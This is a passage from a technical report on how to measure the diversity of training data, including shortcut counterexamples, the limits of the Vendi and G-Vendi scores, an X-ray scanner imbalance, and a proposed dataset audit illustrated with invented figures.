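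The inference experiment included HANS, the test for the word-overlap shortcut. The researchers trained the same model on several datasets. MNLI and SNLI are standard datasets, and WANLI is a smaller one that people and a language model wrote together. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Number of examples | HANS | Average over eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | 78.5 | 61.5 |
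| WANLI | 103,000 | 89.3 | 65.7 |
| WANLI, MNLI and SNLI | 943,000 | 80.2 | 66.2 |
| Prismatic Synthesis | 515,000 | 92.4 | 74.3 |

Adding 840,000 examples from the standard collections to WANLI lowered accuracy on HANS by nine points, although the average over all the tests rose slightly. Accuracy on HANS probably fell because MNLI contains few counterexamples to the word-overlap shortcut, so adding it diluted those in WANLI. Prismatic Synthesis did best on HANS, but it started from WANLI, which had already produced most of the gain over MNLI on that test.

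### Testing the metrics

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score's correlation with performance doesn't prove that it measures diversity, because the score could reflect something else that helps a model. The paper separates diversity into variety, which is the number of categories in the data; balance, which is how evenly the examples fill them; and disparity, which is how different the categories are from one another.

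The researchers built sequences of 10,000-item datasets, changing only one component at a time. To increase variety, they raised the number of categories from 10 to 50. To increase disparity, they kept 50 categories but spread them across more broad groups, from 10 up to 50. Some datasets contained artificial points, and others contained Wikipedia texts sorted by topic. A good measure should change in the right direction along each sequence.

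Several of the 21 measures tested beat mean pairwise distance, the most widely used, on all three components. Graph entropy, which links the embeddings into a network and measures its structure, did best overall. Disparity was the hardest component to detect, and all the tests were harder with real text than with artificial points. The benchmark tested whether a score responds to diversity, not whether the diversity helps a model, and it did not include NovelSum or G-Vendi.

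The evidence for G-Vendi has other limits. For each task, all the training sets came from one pool that a single language model had generated, so the quality of the examples hardly varied. Jung and colleagues warn that the correlation appears only when quality is carefully controlled, and that G-Vendi cannot by itself compare two datasets from different sources. The student models were also small, and the researchers tested larger ones, up to 8 billion parameters, on only five training sets. The more varied sets again did better, but five sets are too few to establish a correlation of 0.90 for those models.

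In the study with problem-solving strategies, the best models tended to be trained on data with higher Vendi scores, but performance did not rise steadily with the score. Sourget and colleagues found an even weaker relationship in medical images. They trained a classifier to detect a collapsed lung, using either all the X-rays in a collection or only those from one sex or one of two scanners. AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

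| Training images | Number | With a collapsed lung | Vendi score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86,460 | 306 | 5.2 | 0.80 |
| Male patients | 43,625 | 196 | 5.1 | 0.81 |
| Female patients | 42,823 | 110 | 5.2 | 0.76 |
| Philips scanner | 43,047 | 270 | 6.1 | 0.65 |
| ImagingDynamics scanner | 43,413 | 36 | 4.0 | 0.55 |

The set with the highest Vendi score produced the second-worst classifier, and the rank correlation between the last two columns is only 0.1. Five sets are too few for a firm conclusion, and the number of patients with the condition also varied between sets. In a second experiment, with altered images of handwritten digits, Sourget and colleagues tracked how a classifier's confidence in the right answer changed during training and found no clear relationship between these changes and the diversity scores.

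One score that did better on the X-rays, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the training images with a reference set. The researchers used the test images as the reference, so the score measured how closely the training data resembled the test data. A developer usually doesn't have such a set, but the result suggests that it helps to compare training data with a specific target.

Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, also use a target, in this case a small reference set. They measure how much a model's loss on that set changes when a whole group of examples is added to the training data. This change can differ greatly from the average effect of adding each example alone. If a model would learn almost the same thing from two examples, each may be useful alone, but the second adds little once the first is in the training data.

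To show this, they assembled groups of examples with the same average individual value, drawing each group from between 1 and 20 clusters. The groups' actual effects on the loss varied widely. In one experiment, they used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on groups of 128 problems. Its average score on six benchmarks was 35.2% when they chose groups by joint effect, 34.2% when they chose at random, and 33.5% when they chose by individual effects. These differences are small. Measuring every group's joint effect takes a lot of training, so Jiao and Xiong suggest using the diversity of gradients within a group to decide which groups to measure.

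### What a diversity score cannot show

A survey by Wu (2026), *Data Optimization for LLMs*, lists diversity separately from coverage of the domains, tasks and inputs that a model will encounter in use, although elsewhere it describes diversity as a kind of coverage. The difference matters because a diversity score doesn't measure whether a dataset contains the kinds of problem the model needs to learn. If one dataset contains four unrelated kinds of problem and another contains four other unrelated kinds, both have a Vendi score of 4, but a model that needs the first four would learn none of them from the second dataset.

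The same is true of shortcuts. A score based on embeddings of the questions alone would stay the same if someone changed every answer in the dataset. Measures that include the answer are not much better at detecting rare counterexamples. Suppose 10,000 examples have a G-Vendi score of 100, and a developer adds one counterexample whose gradient is at right angles to all the others. The score rises to about 100.06. In the persona experiment, scores for sets of 10,000 varied by about 1 between runs, so this increase would be too small to notice.

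G-Vendi is also unchanged when a gradient's direction is reversed, because its formula depends on each gradient multiplied by itself. In the earlier calculation with a single adjustable number, examples that fit the shortcut push that number up and counterexamples push it down. Scaled to length 1, their gradients are opposites, so G-Vendi is 1 whether none or half of the examples are counterexamples. Real gradients have many other components, and a counterexample may differ from ordinary examples in several of them, but a high score is still not evidence that any example contradicts a particular shortcut.

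A radiology resident whom Sourget and colleagues interviewed named the scanner as the main source of diversity in the X-rays, but adding a second scanner can also introduce an imbalance. Collapsed lungs were about 7.6 times as common in the training images from the Philips scanner as in those from the second scanner. A classifier trained on both gave unusually low probabilities to the test patients who had the condition and whose images came from the second scanner. A classifier trained without that scanner's images did better on them. There were only three such patients, but a simple count of the training images shows the imbalance.

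### What a fuller audit would report

Such counts could be part of an audit that lists specific shortcuts, combinations and tasks. The experiments described so far suggest five measurements. The table illustrates them with invented figures for a set of 100,000 arithmetic word problems that a program generated from templates.

| Measurement | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Feature–label correlations | 20,000 problems contain "altogether", and 19,980 of them are additions |
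| Counterexample rate | 20 in 100,000, all from two templates |
| Combinations filled | 60 of the 100 pairings of 4 operations with 25 settings |
| Distinct tasks | 40 templates, equivalent to 12 equally common ones |
| Independent tests | 98% correct on held-back problems, 71% on problems from other sources |

**Feature–label correlations.** An auditor can compare how often each answer occurs across values of a simple feature, such as whether a word appears, how long the problem is or which scanner took an image. A language model can suggest further rules to check, as in the search for shortcuts in theory-of-mind datasets. A strong correlation is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove a flaw, because some features legitimately affect the answer. In the logic puzzles, for example, adding rules makes a query more likely to be true. The check also covers only the features that someone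 thought of, and it can miss a shortcut that combines several features that look harmless separately.

**Counterexample rate.** After naming a possible shortcut, the auditor counts the examples on which it gives the wrong answer. In the X-ray data, the rule "images from the second scanner show no collapsed lung" fails on 36 of 86,460 training images, or about 1 in 2,400. The report should give the number of distinct counterexamples as well as the rate, since a model can memorise a few that occur repeatedly. If a check of 3,000 random problems finds no counterexample, the rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, by the earlier calculation.

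The shortcut's accuracy alone would not be enough to measure coverage, because two datasets can each have a counterexample rate of 1%, but one may have many kinds of counterexample while the other uses a single template. Adding opposite-answer pairs, as in the logic puzzles, is one way to raise the rate without adding a new clue, though it doesn't guarantee that a model learns the intended rule.

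If the parts of a problem are known, the auditor can list which combinations of them occur in the training set, how often each occurs, and what share of all possible combinations is covered. The auditor should also report whether a chain of training examples connects every part to every other, and how many parts were considered at once. The video experiments showed that covering every pair may not be enough, and larger groups are harder to cover because there are more of them. With 20 kinds of object, there are 190 pairs but 4,845 groups of four.

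**Distinct tasks.** The audit should state how it defines a task, how many tasks there are and how unevenly the examples are spread among them, since a program with 40 templates may produce most of its output from a few. The effective number of tasks, 1/Σw², where w is each task's share of the examples, combines the count and the spread. The count alone doesn't show whether there are enough tasks, because the thresholds found in small experiments varied widely.

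**Independent tests.** A test made by the same program as the training data has the same gaps. Singh and colleagues compared datasets generated by several companies' models, so they tested on an in-house set of prompts, which they describe as a sample of real medical queries, instead of any generator's own data. The principle is sound, but their company sells one of the generators, and the test set is private, so others cannot check the results. A test from another source can still share a shortcut with the training data, so it is better to have several, written by different people or programs. The audit should apply the same feature counts to each test to check that the suspected shortcuts give wrong answers there.

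The first four measurements require someone to name the relevant features, parts or tasks, which is practical for templates, logic puzzles and many medical datasets. For a large collection of web text or worked solutions, an auditor might use skill tags or clusters of gradients as rough substitutes, then read examples from each group to see what they share. Reading the examples can't reveal kinds of problem that the dataset lacks, so the auditor still has to identify those from other sources.
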